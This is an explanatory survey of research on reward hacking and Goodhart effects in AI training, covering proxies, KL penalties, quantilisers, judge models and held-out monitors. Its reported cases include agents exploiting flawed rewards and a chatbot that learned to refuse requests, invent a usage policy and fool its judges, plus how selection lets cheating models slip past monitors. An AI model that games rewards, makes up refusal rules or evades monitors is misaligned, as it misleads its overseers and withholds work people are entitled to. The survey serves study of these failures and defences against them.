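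Their argument gives a good reason for caution but does not show that strong effects are the default. The proofs cover a few chosen distributions, and an error's tail might be light even if nobody can measure it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses a similar model with independent error and reaches a more conditional conclusion, that optimisation should be limited if the error is heavy-tailed but can proceed freely if it is light-tailed.

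El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate that a score may have a ceiling while the harm it misses has none. This would be another reason to expect heavy tails where rare disasters are possible, and the largest errors in the score would then be the worst outcomes. For example, a coding agent can pass at most 100% of its tests, but it could do almost any amount of damage by deleting other people's files.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

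Unhackability, discussed earlier with the racing boat, is a more demanding standard. It requires that the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*).

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it ranks the attic above the other two rooms combined, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot always follows a fixed plan. Some pairs of plans tie under either the proxy or the owner's reward but not both, but no pair is ranked in opposite orders.

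That protection disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with 50% probability and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans the kitchen. The first policy has a higher expected proxy reward (0.5 versus 0) but a lower expected true reward (0.5 versus 1).

This is an instance of the earlier theorem. When an agent may use any probabilistic policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or at least one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

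The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. The agent can use the coin to choose between these two policies. As the probability of choosing the best policy rises from 0% to 100%, the value of this mixture rises steadily from the minimum to the maximum under each reward, so under each reward every other policy is worth the same as some mixture. If a policy matched the 30% mixture under the true reward and the 60% mixture under the proxy, the 45% mixture would be better than that policy under the true reward and worse under the proxy. The pair would then be hackable, contrary to the assumption. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, which makes the two rankings identical. Agents that choose actions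 based only on the current situation can't follow a remembered coin toss, and the proof for them is harder.

The result still holds if the agent uses only policies that come close to the highest proxy reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the exception for finite sets of policies, such as all the fixed plans in a finite environment, needs one more condition. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward must rank the policies in order along the line, rank them in reverse or treat them all as equal, which rules out a harmless difference.

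*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also considers agents that train with the correct reward in an inaccurate simulation. Optimisation can exploit the inaccuracies much as it can exploit a flawed reward. The paper finds that conditions guaranteeing an unhackable reward for a finite set of policies do not guarantee a safe simulation. For driving models, replacing a flawed metric with a simulator still leaves an approximation to exploit.

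### How much the theorem says about practice

A hackable proxy can still be safe to use. The definition of hackability counts a pair of policies even if training would never find them, and even if the difference in true reward is tiny. It also counts harmless discoveries. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, yet a policy that did so while leaving the dishes dirty would make the dishwashing reward hackable.

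Experiments give some idea of how often the true reward declines. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in small grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They made proxies at various distances from each true reward by blending it with another random reward, then increased the optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward was lower at full pressure than at an earlier peak.

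*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a geometric explanation of why training on a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The visit counts of all possible policies form a many-sided solid, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, early training almost always improves both. Once training reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

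The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated the worlds and the proxies, and it counts even slight declines, so it can't serve as a failure rate for real systems. Skalse and colleagues cite a less artificial study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in which five of nine hand-made proxies led to reward hacking, though those researchers were looking for failures. Together, the two studies suggest that hacking is common enough to test for but far from inevitable. The theorem shows that developers can't prove a proxy safe against every policy, so they have to examine the policies that training produces.

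### Four difficulties of imitation

Imitation avoids having to define good behaviour, but it has difficulties of its own. A better metric could solve some of them.

Rare decisive actions, such as grasping the right toy, have little effect on an average. Weighting them more heavily can fix this. In the earlier example of two household agents, weighting the grasp about 2.3 times as heavily as a routine step would be enough to rank the more successful agent first. Someone still has to identify the decisive actions, which is easier when the task is picking up a toy than when it is a long conversation.

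A copy also reaches states that the demonstrator never reached, and no metric calculated from the recordings alone can measure how it behaves there. Suppose two driving models make the same predictions in every recorded situation, but after drifting, one steers back to the lane and the other steers further away. Both must get the same score. Telling them apart requires letting the models drive or asking an expert what to do in the new situations.

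The spread of human choices is easier to handle, because log-likelihood already corrects the bias towards the single most popular choice. The remaining work is to include enough of the history behind each choice.

People also disagree over which differences matter, as with the King that wandered off the Queen's trail. They have to choose a standard before a metric can apply it.

Fixing one difficulty can leave another in place or bring it back. Log-likelihood handles spread well, but in the virtual house it gave idle moments too much weight. Reweighting the moments then requires someone to judge which differences matter.

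### When maximising a proxy is harmful

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when fully maximising a proxy does harm. Neth uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several valuable features and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy includes only some of these features. Maximising it drives the others to their lowest possible level, because any resources still supporting them could be used to raise an included feature instead.

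This is not always bad, since the omitted features might matter very little. Neth therefore adds two conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", every best possible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. "Actual Balance" is stronger, requiring that some omitted feature is above its minimum now and that any possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

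Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, with a total value of x + y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

In the best state, x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A proxy that counts only happiness leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss for a world that starts with 3 of each, but a small gain for one that starts with 2 of each. Minimal Balance holds for both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only for the world that starts with 3 of each.

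The route the optimization takes also matters. Suppose happiness and beauty both start at 2, and happiness rises first while beauty stays the same. Happiness can reach 4 before the resources run out, since 2^4 + 2^2 = 20, for a total value of 6. Raising happiness further adds only 0.25 and reduces beauty to 0, so most of the damage comes from the last small improvement in the proxy.

Actual Balance plausibly holds for many real proxies. Software teams would probably rather keep the code they have than accept completely unreadable code that passes a few more tests. But Neth's result concerns the end of the process and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. Neth accepts that proxies may be fine if nobody optimizes them too hard.

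The case for proxies is that real training usually stops well short of the maximum. In the model, an optimiser can trade any valuable feature for any other, but in practice many of them improve together. Code that passes a broad set of tests usually works. Waymo's larger models predicted human drivers better and failed less often in simulation. Even in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the chatbots' answers improved substantially before they got worse. Despite their pessimistic theorem, Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking by taking some care.

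That record is evidence that moderate optimisation works, but what counts as moderate depends on the system. A more capable agent can find more ways to raise its score without doing the task. Tests that were adequate for a model that could only write code may be inadequate for one that can work out how the tests are run. Better proxies allow more optimisation before they fail, as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A proxy that is good enough today therefore has to improve along with the systems it trains.

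## Ways to limit the damage from a proxy

Some remedies suit only one kind of system. DAgger needs an expert to label new situations, and inoculation prompting needs a model that follows written instructions. Others work with almost any proxy. Developers can optimise the proxy less, measure more carefully, treat the proxy as evidence of what they wanted, or check it against measures they keep out of training.

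### Stopping early

In Gao and colleagues' chatbot experiments, the true score rose before it fell, so stopping at the peak would have kept the whole gain. But the peak is hard to find without collecting many human ratings.

For best-of-n sampling, OpenAI describes a way to get more out of a limited number of ratings. Developers collect N answers, have people rate them all, and sort them by proxy score from lowest to highest. They can then calculate how often each answer would win if a program drew n of the N at random and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The answer in position i wins if the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it:

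probability that answer i wins = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose four answers, in order of proxy score, have human ratings of 1, 4, 6 and 3. A random answer has an average rating of 3.5. The best of two averages (1 × 4 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 3) / 6, or 4.17, the best of three 3.75 and the best of four 3. The developers should therefore choose from two answers at a time.

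A safe amount of optimisation for one proxy may be far too much for another. OpenAI's summarisation models could typically move about 10 nats in KL divergence before quality fell. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, rewarded a model for sounding like a lawyer, and its accuracy on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps. The recorded KL divergence was then about 0.007. Even if that is an average per token, the total is less than 2 nats for the longest answers allowed. When a proxy is invalid from the start, there may be no good point to stop optimising.

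*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that weaker optimisation may not be worthwhile, because it restricts useful planning along with reward hacking. It also describes a more selective limit, myopic training, which ignores results beyond a short time horizon. Farquhar and colleagues combined myopic training with an overseer's approval of each step, which prevented some hacks that take several steps to set up.

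### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

objective = expected proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

The reference policy is normally the model before reinforcement learning. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If one answer scores 3 points more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 20 when β is 1, but only 2.7 when β is 3.

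How well a KL penalty works depends on how common large errors are in the proxy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can allow large real gains when errors are light-tailed, but that it can fail when they are heavy-tailed. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Raising the average error by 100 then requires a KL divergence from the reference policy of at least 100² / 2, or 5,000 nats. If instead the chance of an error above x is x^−2.5, one reference answer in 10 billion has an error above 10,000. A policy could give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise copy the reference. Its average reward would rise by about 100 or more with a KL divergence of only 0.17 nats, but it would be no more useful. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, but future ones may not.

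Experiments with KL penalties have had mixed results. In a chatbot experiment in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), optimising without a penalty lowered the "true" score, which came from a larger reward model, from 16.4 to 9.2, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8. But a penalty can suppress useful learning. In one setting from *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was reducing reward hacking by itself, and a stronger KL penalty cancelled that benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

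*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that penalizing a policy's distance from a reference policy limits how far it moves but not in which direction. The penalty keeps reward hacking rare only if the reference policy rarely hacks and the limit is tight. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it does not fix the faulty proxy. Some developers have dropped it when training models to reason, since good reasoning may require a large change from the original model.

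### Quantilisers

A quantiliser picks at random from the best fraction q of ordinary actions instead of the single best one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It needs a base distribution that gives the probability of each ordinary action, for instance how likely a person is to take it. The quantiliser ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from that fraction. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary optimiser.

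Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the guarantee. Each action that the quantiliser keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, apart from one on the boundary, which may gain less. The others have a probability of zero. If Q(a) is the quantiliser's probability of choosing action a, then Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q. Let h(a) be the harm from action a that the proxy misses, and assume it is never negative. Adding up over all actions gives

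expected harm = Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ Σ D(a) × h(a) / q = (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

If q is 0.01 and ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of 0.001, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 0.1. It reaches this limit if every harmful action ranks in the top 1%. For example, if one ordinary action in 1,000 does 1 unit of harm, such actions could make up a tenth of the top 1%.

The quantiliser's guarantee is much stronger than the one from a KL limit. The quantiliser in the example has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from ordinary behaviour. Another policy with the same divergence could choose the harmful actions about 75% of the time, because a KL limit bounds the average change in log probability, not the largest. Best-of-n sampling has a guarantee similar to the quantiliser's, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely.

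A limit of 0.1 is still too high if the harm is a catastrophe, and the guarantee fails if hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden cost of 100. Ordinary behaviour then has an average hidden value of zero, but a quantiliser with q = 0.5 could choose only the costly half. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If a quantiliser with q = 0.1 makes ten separate choices, a particular ten-step plan can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under ordinary behaviour.

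Carey tested quantilisers on three tasks by training them to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. On all three, they did better on the true objective than a reward-trained agent. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better on a hopping robot task, where the proxy rewarded leaning forward. Quantilisers did somewhat worse on a car-driving task and video pinball, although pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

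### Correlated proxies

Designers usually choose a proxy because it agrees with their aim across the behaviour they have in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this agreement. They call a proxy "r-correlated" if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. Optimising a metric that had no positive correlation with the true reward doesn't count as reward hacking.

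In one simulation, a few self-driving cars are optimised to raise the average speed of all traffic. In ordinary driving, higher speeds usually mean shorter journeys. But these cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true gain:

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

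Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is based on the ratio of how often the new policy visits each situation and action to how often the base policy does. It equals the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.9 and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.375. If χ² is 4 instead, the formula guarantees an improvement only when the proxy gain is more than 1.2.

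The result suggests two changes to the usual KL penalty. One is to compare how often the trained and base policies reach each situation, as well as what they do there. In a simulated diabetes task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time has similar action probabilities to the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The other is to replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which penalises very unusual behaviour more. If a behaviour becomes 10,000 times as common, the term averaged for it is ln 10,000, or about 9.2, in KL divergence and about 10,000 in χ² divergence.

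The table gives the true reward in five simulations, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
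| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty did better in all five, though only slightly for the chatbot. In the pandemic task it avoided the disaster but achieved little of the possible improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also used the true reward to identify the best penalty strength, which developers can't do when they don't know the true reward.

### Closeness as a measure of imitation

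Quantilisers and penalties both rely on resemblance to trusted behaviour, so the difficulties of measuring imitation affect them too. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. In practice, it is often a model trained to imitate people, and a system that stays close to this model can still behave differently from the people.

Suppose a person never insults anyone, but a model trained on their conversations gives insults a probability of 1% because the conversations aren't enough to rule them out. The divergence from the person to the model is only about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

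Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, demonstrated a version of this problem with the open language model Mixtral. An agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward rose with how positive the student sounded, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth half the maximum. When the agent could diverge from Mixtral by up to 20 nats over the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. Starting the silence used much of the 20 nats, but continuing it used little because Mixtral by then gave more silence a high probability. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

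A limit of 10 nats allows a policy to always behave in a way that the reference would in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. They propose an imitator that considers several plausible models of the person, gives each action the lowest probability that any model gives it, and asks for help when the models disagree. If one of the models is correct, a policy that stays close to this imitator also stays close to the person. But nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator efficiently.

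A policy's closeness to the reference policy can also be hard to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a classifier that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, much as GAIL does. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that this classifier was trained too little, so the policy still entered situations that the reference never visited. Training the classifier longer reduced this considerably.

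Even a perfect measurement might not help if the right behaviour is as unusual as the exploit. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) checked whether any penalty strength would rank a good policy above both a cautious starting policy and one that exploited the reward. In a small game about moving rocks and diamonds, no penalty strength did so in any of ten runs. In another game, a suitable strength existed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how they defined the policies and the penalty.

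### Measuring more carefully

A second metric helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Developers can combine several reward models into an ensemble and use, for example, the lowest of their scores. Liu, Sun and Zheng tested an ensemble on a chatbot and found only a limited improvement over the reference policy. Reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share many mistakes, such as scoring long answers too highly.

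Another option is to use a more capable judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judge models to reproduce the scores of a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, then trained chatbots to score well with the small judges. When the small judges scored responses without reasoning first, the chatbots' scores from them kept rising, but their scores from the large judge eventually fell. Giving these judges rubrics (written lists of criteria) did not solve the problem, and neither did adding a KL penalty to the chatbots' training. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the large judge also rated the resulting chatbots highly.

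Those high ratings came from another exploit. One chatbot, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that prohibited them, and declare its refusal appropriate. This fooled gpt-oss-120b, even though the researchers had added instructions to guard against such tricks. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred the chatbot's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of creative writing comparisons. The large judge did not train the chatbot directly, but the small judge had learned from the large judge's scores and reasoning and evidently shared its weakness.

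Rubrics may work better when researchers derive them from known results. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, had a program repeatedly revise a rubric to bring a judge's verdicts closer to the real outcomes of agents' tasks. On new customer-service tasks, the rate at which the judge passed failed attempts fell from 17.3% to 11.5%. Focusing on this error makes sense because approving a broken agent is usually worse than rejecting a working one. But the difference came from only three attempts, and overall agreement with the outcomes was not significantly better than with a generic rubric.

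Social scientists have long tested whether exams and questionnaires measure what they should. They check whether a test covers the whole ability, agrees with other measures of it, is unaffected by irrelevant differences and predicts later results. METR checked coverage by comparing coding tests with maintainers' reviews. To check for the effect of irrelevant differences, researchers can compare a pneumonia classifier's scores with those of a rule that uses only the patient's hospital.

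Editing a few answers and rescoring them can expose a bad metric before anyone relies on it. Sahoo and Shenk designed a "Confidence Theater Score" to measure how much an answer sounded like a lawyer's, combining citations, legal terms and length. The score depended mostly on length, and an extra citation hardly changed it. Adding citations to a few answers would have revealed this. After training, almost every answer scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished between them.

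A metric that passes validity checks on ordinary outputs can still fail once a system is trained to optimise it. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, judges that reasoned and judges that didn't agreed with a large judge to a similar extent on a fixed set of answers, yet training on their scores gave very different results. A validity test for a proxy objective should therefore include outputs from systems trained against it.

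### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017. An ordinary agent takes its reward as a complete statement of what the designers want. With inverse reward design, the agent treats the reward as a clue, on the assumption that the designers chose it because it led to good behaviour in the situations they were considering. By Bayes' rule,

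probability of a true reward, given the proxy ∝ prior probability × probability that the designers would choose this proxy if that were the true reward

Suppose designers reward a delivery robot for short routes and test it on paths and lawns. It then encounters wet concrete for the first time. The designers would have written the same reward whether or not they minded footprints in concrete, so the reward is no evidence that crossing is acceptable. If crossing gains 5 points but the robot assigns a 10% probability to a hidden harm worth a loss of 100, the expected result is 5 − 10 = −5, and the robot should go round. At a probability of 2%, the expected result is +3, which favours crossing, though a robot that plans for the worst plausible case would still go round.

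The method needs a list of possible true rewards that includes the right one, and a realistic model of how designers choose proxies. An agent can also be too cautious to be useful. If any unfamiliar surface might carry a 100-point penalty, a robot that always plans for the worst may never deliver anything.

Liu, Sun and Zheng's method requires designers to know less. It assumes only that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. Their formula raises the guaranteed true gain from 0.375 to about 0.46 in the earlier example, where r was 0.8, the proxy gain 0.9 and χ² 1. Their agents did better under worst-case rewards than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which is partly to be expected because they were trained for the worst case.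 Designers also have to estimate r, because the method can't determine it.

Opryshko and colleagues use an agent's early experience to judge its later experience. The agent first learns from data that contains no exploits. When a later experience brings an unexpected reward, their method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It scores both copies using what the agent had already learned to value, and discards the experience if the copy trained on it scores worse.

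In four small games and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward. It also accepted a bonus that didn't interfere with the task. But it needs clean data to start from, and it became less reliable when the researchers increased the number of supervisors shown in one game from one to ten, a change that didn't affect the task.

### Measures kept out of training

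Developers can also record a measure without training on it and watch whether it still agrees with the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk did this with the open model Qwen3-8B. They rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length in its answers to yes-or-no legal questions, and separately recorded whether the answers were correct. On 320 new questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, despite a KL penalty.

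Most of the fall came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted "yes" or "no" dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. The reward favoured responses longer than the program's length limit, and the answer was supposed to come last, so the limit probably cut off many responses before the answer.

The researchers tracked the correlation between proxy reward and correctness over a moving window of responses. It ended at −0.020, so higher rewards no longer went with better answers. But it had been near zero for much of training, which suggests that lawyerly style was a poor measure of legal reasoning from early on, rather than becoming one through optimisation.

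The choice of held-out measure also mattered. Sahoo and Shenk scored a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. Before training, about 50% of answers were correct and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, about 7.2% were correct and 3.7% wrong, for an average of 0.035. The average changed little despite the large drop in accuracy because missing answers replaced wrong ones as well as correct ones. Recording the share of missing answers separately would have made the problem obvious.

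A held-out measure loses value once developers use it to choose between models. Suppose 80 of 100 trained models cheat, and a monitor flags 90% of the cheating models and no honest ones. The developers discard the 72 flagged models and keep the other 28. If they run the monitor again and get the same results, it will flag none of the 28, although 8 of them (29%) cheat. They need a different monitor to find those 8.

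Using a measure to choose between trained models puts less pressure on it than training on it directly. Keeping the best of 20 models amounts to about 2 nats of optimisation by the formula for best-of-n sampling, so a good measure may still be reliable after a few such choices. Developers can use one measure for these choices and reserve another for a final check. But if they keep training new models until one passes the final check, they are selecting on that check too.
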